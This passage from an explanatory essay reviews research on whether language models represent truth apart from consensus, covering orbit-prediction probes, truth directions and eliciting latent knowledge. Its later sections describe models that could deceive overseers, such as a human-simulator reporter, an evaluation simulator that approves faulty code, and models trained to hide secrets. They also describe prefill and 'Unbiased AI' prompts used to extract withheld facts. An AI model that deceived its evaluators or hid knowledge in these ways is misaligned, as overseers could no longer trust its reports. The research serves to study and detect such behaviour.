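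A success would therefore be convincing only if the model derived the right equations step by step from ideas available in 1911, and if researchers searched its corpus for passages that gave the answer away. Hassabis's question remains open.

### Mathematics and proof checking

Mathematics is the clearest case of answers that existing text already determines. The axioms and definitions settle most conjectures without any experiment, but not all. For example, the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets.

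The rules of arithmetic can settle a question long before anyone finds the answer. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured, as part of a more general claim, that it takes at least five fifth powers of positive whole numbers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966, the mathematicians Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer search to find four that do:

$$27^5+84^5+110^5+133^5=144^5$$

A model that only predicted what mathematicians before 1966 would write next might well have favored Euler's conjecture, although the arithmetic in their books implied that it was false. Anyone with a calculator can check the equation that disproves the conjecture, which is much easier than finding it.

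AI systems can search for proofs too. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. The problems were new, so their solutions were probably not in AlphaProof's training data.

This success depends on more than prediction training, which gives a model knowledge of mathematics and a sense of which steps usually come next in a proof. Reinforcement learning then rewards whole chains of reasoning that reach a correct result, including chains unlike anything in the corpus. When developers use the model, it can also try many approaches and abandon those that fail.

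Search is far more useful when there is a way to check answers. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt. Over 5,000 independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. If the proofs can't be checked, picking an attempt at random would still succeed only 0.1% of the time.

Programs such as Lean check that every step of a proof follows from the rules. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, so its training could reward proofs that passed. A person still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians care about. For the Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand.

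### Protein design needs a laboratory

A model can also propose a new protein, but it can't confirm by logic alone that the protein works. In principle, the laws of physics determine whether the protein will bind to its target. The exact calculation is far too large to carry out, so someone has to make the protein and test it.

Suppose each of a model's designs has an independent 10% chance of binding, and only laboratory tests can show which ones do. A laboratory would need to test 29 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success. The model would be useful even though it is usually wrong. Developers could also add the test results, which would be new information, to a later model's training data.

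### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A model may also fail to find a law that its data determine, even while predicting those data almost perfectly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter network on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens of planets' positions. On new solar systems, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

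The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

They trained it further on examples of the force on each planet and then had it predict the force elsewhere, but its predictions were poor. They also used a program to search for the formula that best described the predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

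That comparison unfairly favors the simple method, because in the main simulations a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so the network couldn't have learned the mass from the orbit. But this doesn't explain the whole failure. The network also did badly in a test where it only had to predict the force's direction and its relative size along each orbit, which don't depend on the planet's mass. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the paths. It predicted the orbits but again failed to recover the law.

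They also ran a small test on chatbots. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, along with the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in the models' training data. All three models are now old, so the test is weak evidence about current ones.

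Liu, Sanborn and colleagues reply in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that much of the problem lay in how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Before training, a network has no information about which bins are close together, and this one never learned an accurate map of space. Without accurate distances, it couldn't calculate a force that depends on them.

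Liu and colleagues instead gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to stop small errors from building up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. The researchers tested this with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activations.

| Past positions visible | Accuracy of reading the force (*R*²) | Accuracy of reading the ellipse's dimensions (*R*²) |
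|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the networks mostly did what Johannes Kepler had done before Newton, which was to fit an ellipse to the orbit. With two, they computed the force. Newton's laws explain why two can be enough. If **r**<sub>*t*</sub> is the planet's position and Δ*t* is a short time step, then

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{\|\mathbf r_t\|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

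The last term is the effect of gravity, and the network needs nothing else beyond the two positions.

However, this works only if the network has the value of the star's pull, *GM*. Liu and colleagues used the same value for every orbit, but Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass by up to a factor of ten, so two positions wouldn't be enough to predict the next one. The choice of two positions also came from Newton's laws, which someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't know. And although a probe can read the force from the network, this doesn't show that the network could apply it to a new problem, as the original experiment required.

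The networks that saw 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately than those that saw two, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. So when a network is trained only to predict orbits, Kepler's description can give a lower loss than Newton's. Newton's law is more useful for predicting other things, such as how high the tides will be or where a rocket will go. A corpus that also covered those would probably make a network more likely to learn the law, since one formula would then reduce the loss on all of them.

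## Whether models represent truth apart from what people say

Liu and colleagues used probes to read the force of gravity from a network trained only to predict positions. Other researchers have used probes on language models to read whether a statement is true. In many models, the activations for true and false statements fall on opposite sides of a flat boundary, and researchers call the direction that crosses it a truth direction. A corpus doesn't label its sentences as true or false, so this separation needs an explanation. The direction might track what most people say rather than what is true, since the two match for most statements in these experiments.

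### Why truth could help prediction

A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than an encyclopedia to say that the Earth is flat. A predictor that detects one falsehood can therefore assign a higher probability to others. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

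They looked for this pattern in about 71,000 mentions of events in news articles. Annotators had labeled 2.1% of the mentions as certainly false, but when one mention in an article had this label, the chance that another did too was about 4.3%. This is weak support, because the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a minister did not resign would count as a false mention.

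Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial corpus to study the effect without clues from style or topic. Each example has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France's capital, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are right; otherwise, both are random.

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the number of possible attributes, *n*, is large. A network that has memorized the right attributes but ignores the first pair should give the right second attribute a probability of about 0.8. A network that checks the first pair can do better. If the first pair is "France's capital, Rome", it can treat the second attribute as random too. If the first pair has "Paris" instead, it can give the right second attribute a probability close to 1.

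Ignoring the first pair costs −ln ρ when the attributes are right and ln *n* − ln(1 − ρ) when they are random. Checking it reduces these losses to about 0 and ln *n*. On average, checking therefore saves

$$-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

on the second attribute. This is 0.50 when ρ is 0.8, and it peaks at 0.69 when half the examples are true. At 99% true, it is only 0.056.

### How a one-layer network does it

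In the simplest network that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, a single layer multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix *W* and averages the results. Write *e* for a token's vector as input and *u* for the vector that supports predicting it. Let *g*(*x*) be the right attribute for subject *x*, and *g*<sup>−1</sup>(*y*) the subject whose right attribute is *y*. Leaving out terms for position, training produces a matrix with this structure:

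$$We_x=-\alpha_1e_x+\beta_1u_{g(x)},\qquad We_y=\alpha_2e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta_2u_y$$

All four coefficients are positive. "France's capital" adds support for "Paris" and subtracts its own vector. "Paris" subtracts support for "Paris" and adds the vector for "France's capital", so the two contributions tend to cancel. If the text has "Rome" instead of "Paris", nothing cancels. When all four coefficients equal 1, the sum has length 0 for the true pair and length 2 for the false one.

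The network then rescales the vector to a fixed length, a standard step called layer normalization. After a false pair, the leftovers take up part of that length, which weakens the support for the second attribute. Support for "Paris" also remains and competes with the second attribute. The network is therefore confident after a true pair and unsure after a false one, which lowers the loss.

Rescaling also creates the truth direction. Every vector contains a fixed component that marks the token's position, and more of this component remains after rescaling when there are no leftovers. Its size alone separates true pairs from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without rescaling, no flat boundary could separate the two at the first attribute.

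They next trained every part of the network on a corpus with 512 subjects and 99% true examples. Within 1,000 batches, the network had memorized the attributes and gave the right second attribute a probability near 1, even after a false pair. A linear classifier could separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network became less confident after false pairs. This order makes sense because a network has to learn the right attribute before it can detect a wrong one, and in this corpus detecting wrong attributes helps with only a few examples.

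Small networks trained on pairs of English sentences showed the same two phases, although the researchers had again arranged for true sentences to appear together. They also tested Llama 3 8B, which had learned from ordinary text. The right ending to a sentence was about 4.6 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding the average difference between the activations for true and false statements tended to make the right ending more probable again.

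The phases overlapped in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published copies from throughout its training. After 10,000 steps, it completed 55% of the test facts correctly, and a classifier that judged whether the preceding statements were true had an AUROC of 0.67. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random true example above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.) By the end of training, the figures were 88% and 0.83. The researchers found no sign that layer normalization created the direction in this model, so larger models probably use a different mechanism.

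### When no truth direction should form

The formula for the saving implies that a network gains nothing by representing truth if its corpus contains no falsehoods. The fully trained networks formed a truth direction when 99.9% of examples were true, but not when all of them were. The simplified network formed one even from true examples alone, because its fixed averaging always mixed in the first pair. When the researchers made its attention trainable, the network ignored that pair.

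The saving also disappears if falsehoods are scattered at random, because one false statement would then give no information about the next. And a network can't use the truth of statements it has learned nothing about.

Suppose the travel pages that share the wrong date for the bridge are otherwise accurate about distances, ferries and opening hours. The wrong year, 1931, then appears among true statements, so recognizing a page as reliable makes that year more probable. A truth direction learned from this corpus would probably classify 1931 as true. In the artificial corpus, "true" likewise means only the attribute that most often follows a subject, so the experiment explains how a network could learn to represent consensus as well as it explains how one could learn to represent truth.

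### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed a related explanation in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Reliable authors share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can learn to recognize this kind of author, or persona, and write what such an author would write, even on topics it has not seen that particular author write about. This goes further than learning to trust a labeled source, because the model has to group the authors itself.

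Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, an early chatbot, on questions from *TruthfulQA*, the benchmark of popular misconceptions. Before the model began to answer, a classifier using its activations could partly predict whether the answer would be truthful. The classifier's F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, peaked at about 65%, which was better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the activations reflected the question's style or its false assumptions.

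They then trained Alpaca further on some of the benchmark's questions and tested it on others. They also used 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark. TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two collections of ordinary questions, served as controls.

| Further training | Truthful on *TruthfulQA*, judged by a model | Truthful on *TruthfulQA*, judged by people | Truthful on the other benchmark, judged by people |
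|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The questions concerned unrelated facts, so the model could not have learned the test answers from the training answers. But true answers in *TruthfulQA* look different from false ones, and on the other benchmark the gain from training on true answers was within the margin of error, though the harm from training on false answers carried over. That harm fits the persona hypothesis, but the model may instead have learned to accept whatever a question assumes.

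A more controlled experiment used equations by invented authors. Each operator had a "true" meaning and a "false" one, so that 3 op 2 might equal 5 if the operator meant addition and 1 if it meant subtraction. In one corpus, some authors mostly used the true meanings of every operator and others mostly used the false ones. In another, each author was truthful about a different set of operators. Classifiers were better at predicting whether a network would answer truthfully if the network had trained on the first corpus. Networks trained on that corpus also extended an author's truthfulness to an operator that the author had never used in the training data.

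Probes of the network's activations recovered the true answer 92% to 100% of the time and the false one 79% to 96%, whichever author the equation came from. The network apparently worked out both answers and then chose one according to the author. However, Joshi and colleagues had decided at random which meaning to call true. The network had learned which authors agree with one another, and it would have learned the same thing if the labels "true" and "false" had been swapped.

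### A test that could separate truth from consensus

The persona view is that the model represents what kind of author is writing. A stronger view is that it represents whether a statement is true, whoever makes it. Both views predict that a probe will separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan", because reliable authors assert only the true one.

The views disagree about claims that reliable authors get wrong. Suppose encyclopedias give 1931 as the year a bridge opened, but a network has inferred from other evidence that it opened in 1932 and uses that year in calculations. Researchers could train a probe on uncontroversial statements, then apply it to a statement of each date, worded so as not to suggest any particular author. Classing 1932 as true would favor the stronger view, while classing 1931 as true would mean that the direction tracks reliable authors or the consensus.

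The test would reveal little about a network that had not worked out the right year. If a model is wrong, its representation of truth would be wrong too. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) similarly argues that probes may detect what a model internally treats as true rather than what is true. It found that this signal helped predict when a model would take back a wrong answer.

### Training a probe

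To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements that they have labeled true or false and run each one through the model. They record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, where the model has processed the whole statement. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gives a vector *h* of 4,096 numbers. After subtracting the average vector, they fit a list of weights *w* so that

$$P(\text{true})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot h}}$$

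is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The vector *w* is the truth direction. A simpler method takes the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Either way, the researchers then test the direction on statements that they did not use for training.

The pattern depends on the model's trained weights, not just on the probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced Llama 3.1 8B's weights with random ones, and four kinds of probe had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals. With the original weights, all four scored 1.0. The information lies along more than one direction. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trained a second probe at right angles to the first, and it still beat chance.

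The labels are a more serious limitation. If every true statement in the training set is widely believed and every false one is widely rejected, a direction for "widely believed" fits the labels as well as a direction for "true" does. Testing on more statements of the same kind can't distinguish the two.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, pairs each question with both possible answers, such as "Is the Earth flat? Yes" and "Is the Earth flat? No". It normalizes the activations for the two groups separately, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes". It then looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two versions, *p*<sub>+</sub> and *p*<sub>−</sub>, have a low value of

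$$\big(p_+-(1-p_-)\big)^2+\min(p_+,p_-)^2$$

averaged over all the pairs. The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, since exactly one of the answers should be true. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

The method has the mirror problem too, because swapping the two probabilities in every pair leaves the loss unchanged. The method was still influential, because it suggested that researchers could find out what a model represents as true, even on questions they can't answer themselves.

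Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that minimizing the loss doesn't necessarily find truth, because any yes-or-no property of a question can also bring the loss to zero. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 when the question mentions a bridge, and do the reverse when it doesn't. The loss would be zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and each is either 0 or 1.

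A linear probe can find a property only if the model's activations represent it in a suitable form. In several experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the probe found some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. They expect later unsupervised methods to have similar trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates would know.

Consensus satisfies the loss as well as truth does, because if most people would answer "yes", most would not answer "no". The tasks that Burns and colleagues used don't help to separate consensus from truth. One task was to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and the correct label for that is roughly what most readers would say.

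### Transfer and intervention

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) again used labeled statements, and tested whether a probe trained on one topic worked on another. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, so they must have learned something that wasn't specific to numbers.

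They also checked whether the probes were detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Among negated statements, true sentences tended to be less probable than false ones. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on these statements, so the truth probes must have used something other than the probability of the exact wording. That could still be popular belief, since almost everyone agrees that Paris is in France, regardless of how often people write the opposite.

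Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model used the direction. They asked LLaMA 2 to label translations as true or false, and added the truth direction to its activations while it processed false ones. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. A direction taken from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.81 in the larger one.

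This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's answers, but weaker evidence that it represents truth. A direction taken from probable and improbable text that stated no facts scored 0.70 and 0.68. The two researchers say they can't use their simple, uncontroversial statements to distinguish truth from what is "commonly believed".

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that in three newer models, the direction that best detected truthfulness was not the one that best changed it. They used answers from *TruthfulQA*, where truth and popular belief differ. But they computed and tested their directions on the same benchmark, so the probes may have learned what its true answers look like. Reliable authors also repeat well-known corrections to many of the misconceptions.

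### Statements with "not"

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported in 2023 that some earlier truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not", as Marks and Tegmark recount. A probe could fail this way if it had learned to detect whether the things a statement mentions are closely associated. Such a probe could treat "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" alike, because both mention Paris and France, although only the first is true.

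Bao and colleagues argue that the failure was due mostly to the models. They trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. This is a lenient threshold, since 0.5 is chance. The probes failed on all six topics for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but succeeded on four for Llama 3.1 8B and on all six for the 70-billion-parameter chat version. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single statements also beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", though they often did worse with "or".

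Results also depend on which layer is probed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In some early layers, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" mislabeled nearly all negated statements, calling the true ones false and the false ones true. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement. Bao and colleagues used only one layer in each model, so some of the differences they found may come from that choice.

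Negation helps rule out simple word associations, but it can't separate truth from consensus, because adding "not" to a statement reverses both whether it is true and whether most people would accept it. Bao and colleagues used statements about matters on which informed people agree, such as the locations of cities, chemical symbols and the classes of animals.

### Directions that depend on the prompt

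If a model had one general representation of truth, it shouldn't depend much on how a statement is presented. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions in the two cases were almost at right angles. Directions from differently worded questions were much more alike, so whether the prompt asks for a judgment seems to matter more than how it words the question.

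Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct sometimes made probes more general. Probes trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts without this question in the prompt and 1.0 with it. But a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but in a different direction. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The test statements were facts about cities and sums, where the truth matches what people say, so the results don't show which of the two the probes detect.

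Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a similar dependence in directions for whether a model recognizes that someone is testing it. Directions from different prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Directions from the same prompts but different test items had a similarity of 0.9995. Noël did not measure truth directions, though researchers often compute them with the same method.

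A probe's output can also depend on the surrounding text. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) finds this for truth directions, and notes that a probe might respond to how common a belief is, or to what a person in the text would believe. The examples used to train a probe can cause a similar confusion. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a probe can't distinguish the truth from the answer the model's instructions prescribe if it was trained only on examples where the model gives that answer.

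### Beliefs that people have abandoned

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested models on false claims that people once believed. For example, Charles Darwin's contemporaries thought that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous ether. The researchers had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras, and used a truth probe to check whether the models' internal representations changed along with their answers.

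The researchers put the scores on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Further training on examples of a character's speech made Llama 3.3 70B convincing in the role, but raised its scores for mistaken beliefs from the character's era by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that were true and accepted at the time scored 0.86. When they told the trained model that many experts disagreed, it defended the mistaken beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for the true statements.

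So the probe's scores didn't simply track what the current character would say, which counts against the simplest version of the persona view. The role still had some influence. When the model played a character, the scores of falsehoods the character would have believed fell less than the scores of falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

More thorough character training moved the representation further. It raised the scores for mistaken beliefs by 0.12, and the model defended those beliefs 62% of the time. Training on bad medical advice, with no historical character, raised scores by 0.28 for false claims that denied or excused atrocities. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while training on harmful advice changes the model's wider view of the world.

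The experiment separates truth from what people used to believe, but not from what they believe now. Hardly anyone today believes in the ether, so a probe for present-day consensus would also give it a low score.

Slocum and colleagues tested this more directly by training a model on documents that asserted falsehoods. The most plausible falsehoods were the hardest to distinguish from facts in the model's activations. This result doesn't settle the question, because 40,000 documents that agree are evidence, and a model that represented truth as well as it could might reasonably change its estimate of what is true.

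A better test needs a corpus where most of the text is wrong but the rest reveals the error. Researchers could adapt Krestnikov's mathematical corpora, which include added cross-checks, by making the false rule more common than the true one. They could then train a probe on problems where every solution in the corpus is correct, and see whether it classifies the more common false rule or the true one as true.

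## Getting a model to report what it knows

A network may work out that the bridge opened in 1932 and still answer 1931, because most pages give that year. Developers can train it to answer differently, but only by rewarding answers that somebody judges to be right. If the judges also believe 1931, the training will reinforce the wrong answer. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report in which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem and gave it its name.

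### The vault and the camera

In one example, a camera films the inside of a vault that holds a diamond, and an AI system operates the vault's defenses. Part of the system is a large network that predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system chooses actions for which the predicted video shows the diamond safely in place.

This goes wrong if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, because the video looks the same as if the diamond were safe. To predict the video accurately, the network may have to represent both the theft and the picture. The network would then contain the information that the diamond is gone, but nobody could learn this from watching the video.

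The report therefore considers adding a "reporter", a component that reads the network's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Developers train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. They hope it will become a direct translator, which answers from the network's own representation of the diamond, but it may instead become a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude.

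| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator | What people would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief left an empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief left a convincing picture | No | Yes | Yes |

When people judge correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, so adding more such cases can't separate them. Developers could stage some thefts themselves and label them correctly, but only using tricks they can think of and carry out. If the training data includes a trick that fooled them, the human simulator will have the lower loss.

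According to the report, developers can't count on simplicity to lead training to the direct translator. Translation may get harder as the network grows and its concepts become less familiar, while simulating a person stays about as hard as before.

### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system itself considers most likely. An answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if, for every alternative *ŷ*,

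$$\Pr_A(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ \Pr_A(Y=\hat y\mid o)$$

where *o* is everything the system observes and Pr<sub>*A*</sub> gives the system's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues call these probabilities beliefs, without claiming that the system is conscious.

The paper gives the example of a football referee who relies on a linesman to spot offsides. If the linesman is right 99% of the time, a referee who follows his calls is honest even when a call turns out to be wrong. Another referee wrongly suspects the linesman of taking bribes and overrules a correct call. That decision is honest too, although the referee had the evidence to get it right.

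A system's honest answer is also the true one if its observations settle the question and it is capable enough to use them. Developers could then simply reward true answers and get honest ones, without having to know what the system believes. Similarly, a referee who earns a bonus for every call that an infallible video review confirms does best by giving their honest opinion.

The strategy requires an evaluator who can recognize a true answer. People may lack information the system has, or may have it but be unable to use it. For example, a drone might send its laser measurements to both its operator and its AI system, but only the AI system might be able to interpret them.

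### The engineer who checks the code

Friedl and colleagues illustrate their theorems with a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training data. The developers then want to use the model on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Training might produce an evaluation simulator, a model that gives the answers its evaluator would judge correct. This extends the idea of the human simulator to evaluators that aren't people. In this example, the model would approve any faulty code that would fool the engineer.

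Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem about evaluators whose mistakes during training the model can learn to predict. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and misses 80% of the faults that occur when a number gets too large for the computer's memory. When the model recognizes such a fault, answering "correct" matches the engineer's label 80% of the time, and answering "incorrect" matches it only 20% of the time. A model that earns the highest possible reward must therefore approve code that it represents as faulty. The theorem establishes that in cases like this, every model that is optimal for the training reward is dishonest.

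Unpredictable mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels a random 20% of the code, the honest answer still matches the label 80% of the time. Krestnikov's networks showed a similar contrast between random errors and a consistent false rule.

The other theorem covers an engineer who makes no mistakes at all during training. It follows in four steps:

1. The engineer is always right in training, so the rules "give the right answer" and "give the engineer's answer" lead to the same answers there.
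2. Both rules earn the full reward, so a training procedure that responds only to rewards has no reason to prefer either.
3. Some code outside the training set would fool the engineer, and the two rules give different answers for it.
4. The procedure may therefore produce a model that follows the engineer, and the model's training results would look exactly like an honest model's.

### What the theorems leave open

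With a perfect evaluator, the theorem shows only that dishonesty is possible. It doesn't show how likely dishonesty is, because it assumes that training might produce any model that earns the full reward. Real training is more likely to produce some of these models than others. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that neural networks tend to learn simpler rules first. If honesty were reliably the simpler rule, ordinary training might usually produce it.

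The theorem about predictable mistakes has a stronger conclusion, but it applies to models that earn the highest possible reward in every situation, and no real model does. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's mistakes. Other mistakes carried over, so the theorem describes a real pressure to reproduce mistakes in the labels.

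Friedl and colleagues make several other simplifying assumptions:

- The developers and the system divide the world into the same variables. A very advanced system might have no concept that matches a person's question.
- Each question asks for the value of one variable, such as whether the code is correct, and not about causes.
- The evaluator makes the best possible use of the evidence available to them.
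- For the theorem about predictable mistakes, the system's answer affects its reward but nothing else that matters to the reward.

The most important gap is that both theorems concern training that responds only to a model's behavior. Two models that give the same answers may compute them differently, so developers might examine their activations to tell them apart and reward the honest one. Friedl and colleagues leave this to future work. A probe trained only on questions the developers could already answer would not be a complete solution, since it might also have learned what an evaluator would say.

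Economists can reward honesty without knowing the answer, for example with Prelec's scoring method. But such methods work on people who already want the reward, and they give it each time. Developers need a model that stays honest after training, when its answers no longer earn a reward.

### Models trained to keep a secret

To test methods of eliciting knowledge, researchers need a model that has information it doesn't report. Early experiments created such models artificially. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could still often recover the right answers from the models' activations.

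Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret but deny knowing it:

- One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing the word.
- Another followed an extra instruction that the prompt contained in Base64, a simple encoding of text, but would not reveal what the instruction was.
- The third gave advice suited to a user of one gender, but denied knowing the user's gender.

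Neither the secret word nor the user's gender appeared explicitly in the training data, so the models had to infer them from examples, much as GPT-3.5 had inferred that City 50337 was Paris.

A smaller model then acted as an auditor, trying to guess each secret. The most effective methods were to write the start of a message and let the model continue it. For example, the researchers began the model's reply with "My secret is:", or had it complete a message in which the user guesses the secret. These methods succeeded over 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and the user's gender. Guessing at random would have been right half the time for gender, and the auditor had five attempts at the instruction. The methods did worse on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

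Reading the models' activations also helped the auditor, but less. A model can refuse to reveal a secret without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it while it refuses. In an earlier version of the experiment, this approach looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word because the researchers had trained those models without unrelated conversations, which left unusually strong traces of the secret in the activations.

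### Models that withhold censored facts

Artificial secrets may be easier to extract than information that a commercial model withholds. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies models that Chinese developers trained to censor politically sensitive topics. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models often refuse or state falsehoods, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information.

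The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions on 12 topics. They selected 100 that Qwen3-32B tended to answer inaccurately and used 90 of them for the test. To build an answer key, they had GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, answer each question 20 times. They kept more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three answers and that another model had checked.

Three methods worked best:

- **Continuing a document.** The model received plain text without the usual chat formatting. The text showed a censored Chinese chatbot refusing a question and then introduced a reply from an "Unbiased AI", which the model had to write.
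- **Giving examples.** The prompt included 16 earlier questions, unrelated to the censored topics, with correct answers from the same model.
- **Honesty training.** The researchers trained the model further on general examples of honesty, again unrelated to the censored topics.

Honesty training had the largest effect on the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, raising the share of facts it revealed from 26% to 73%. A fact counted as revealed if, over ten answers to each question, the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. The training examples contained none of these facts, so the model must already have known them. The other two methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but no method eliminated every falsehood.

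These methods may not make a model more honest. Examples of random conversations also helped, as did further training on an ordinary chat dataset, and Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of the methods simply disrupt the censorship. Results from artificial models didn't always carry over. Having the model write the user's message worked well on two of Cywiński and colleagues' three secrets, but here it made answers less accurate than doing nothing.

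The "Unbiased AI" prompt raises a harder problem because it has the model write what an uncensored source would say, and a good text predictor could do this whether or not it represented that source as right. In the same documents, the model also wrote falsehoods and attributed them to a censored chatbot. It may have learned both accounts from its corpus, the government's from state media, without representing either as true.

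There is some evidence that the models distinguish the two accounts. When the researchers presented a censored model's own answer to it as another model's, the censored model judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Probes trained on unrelated facts also worked fairly well. However, the researchers left out answers on which their measures of accuracy disagreed, so the remaining ones were easier to judge. When they asked the smaller model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate, it confessed more often after truthful answers than untruthful ones.

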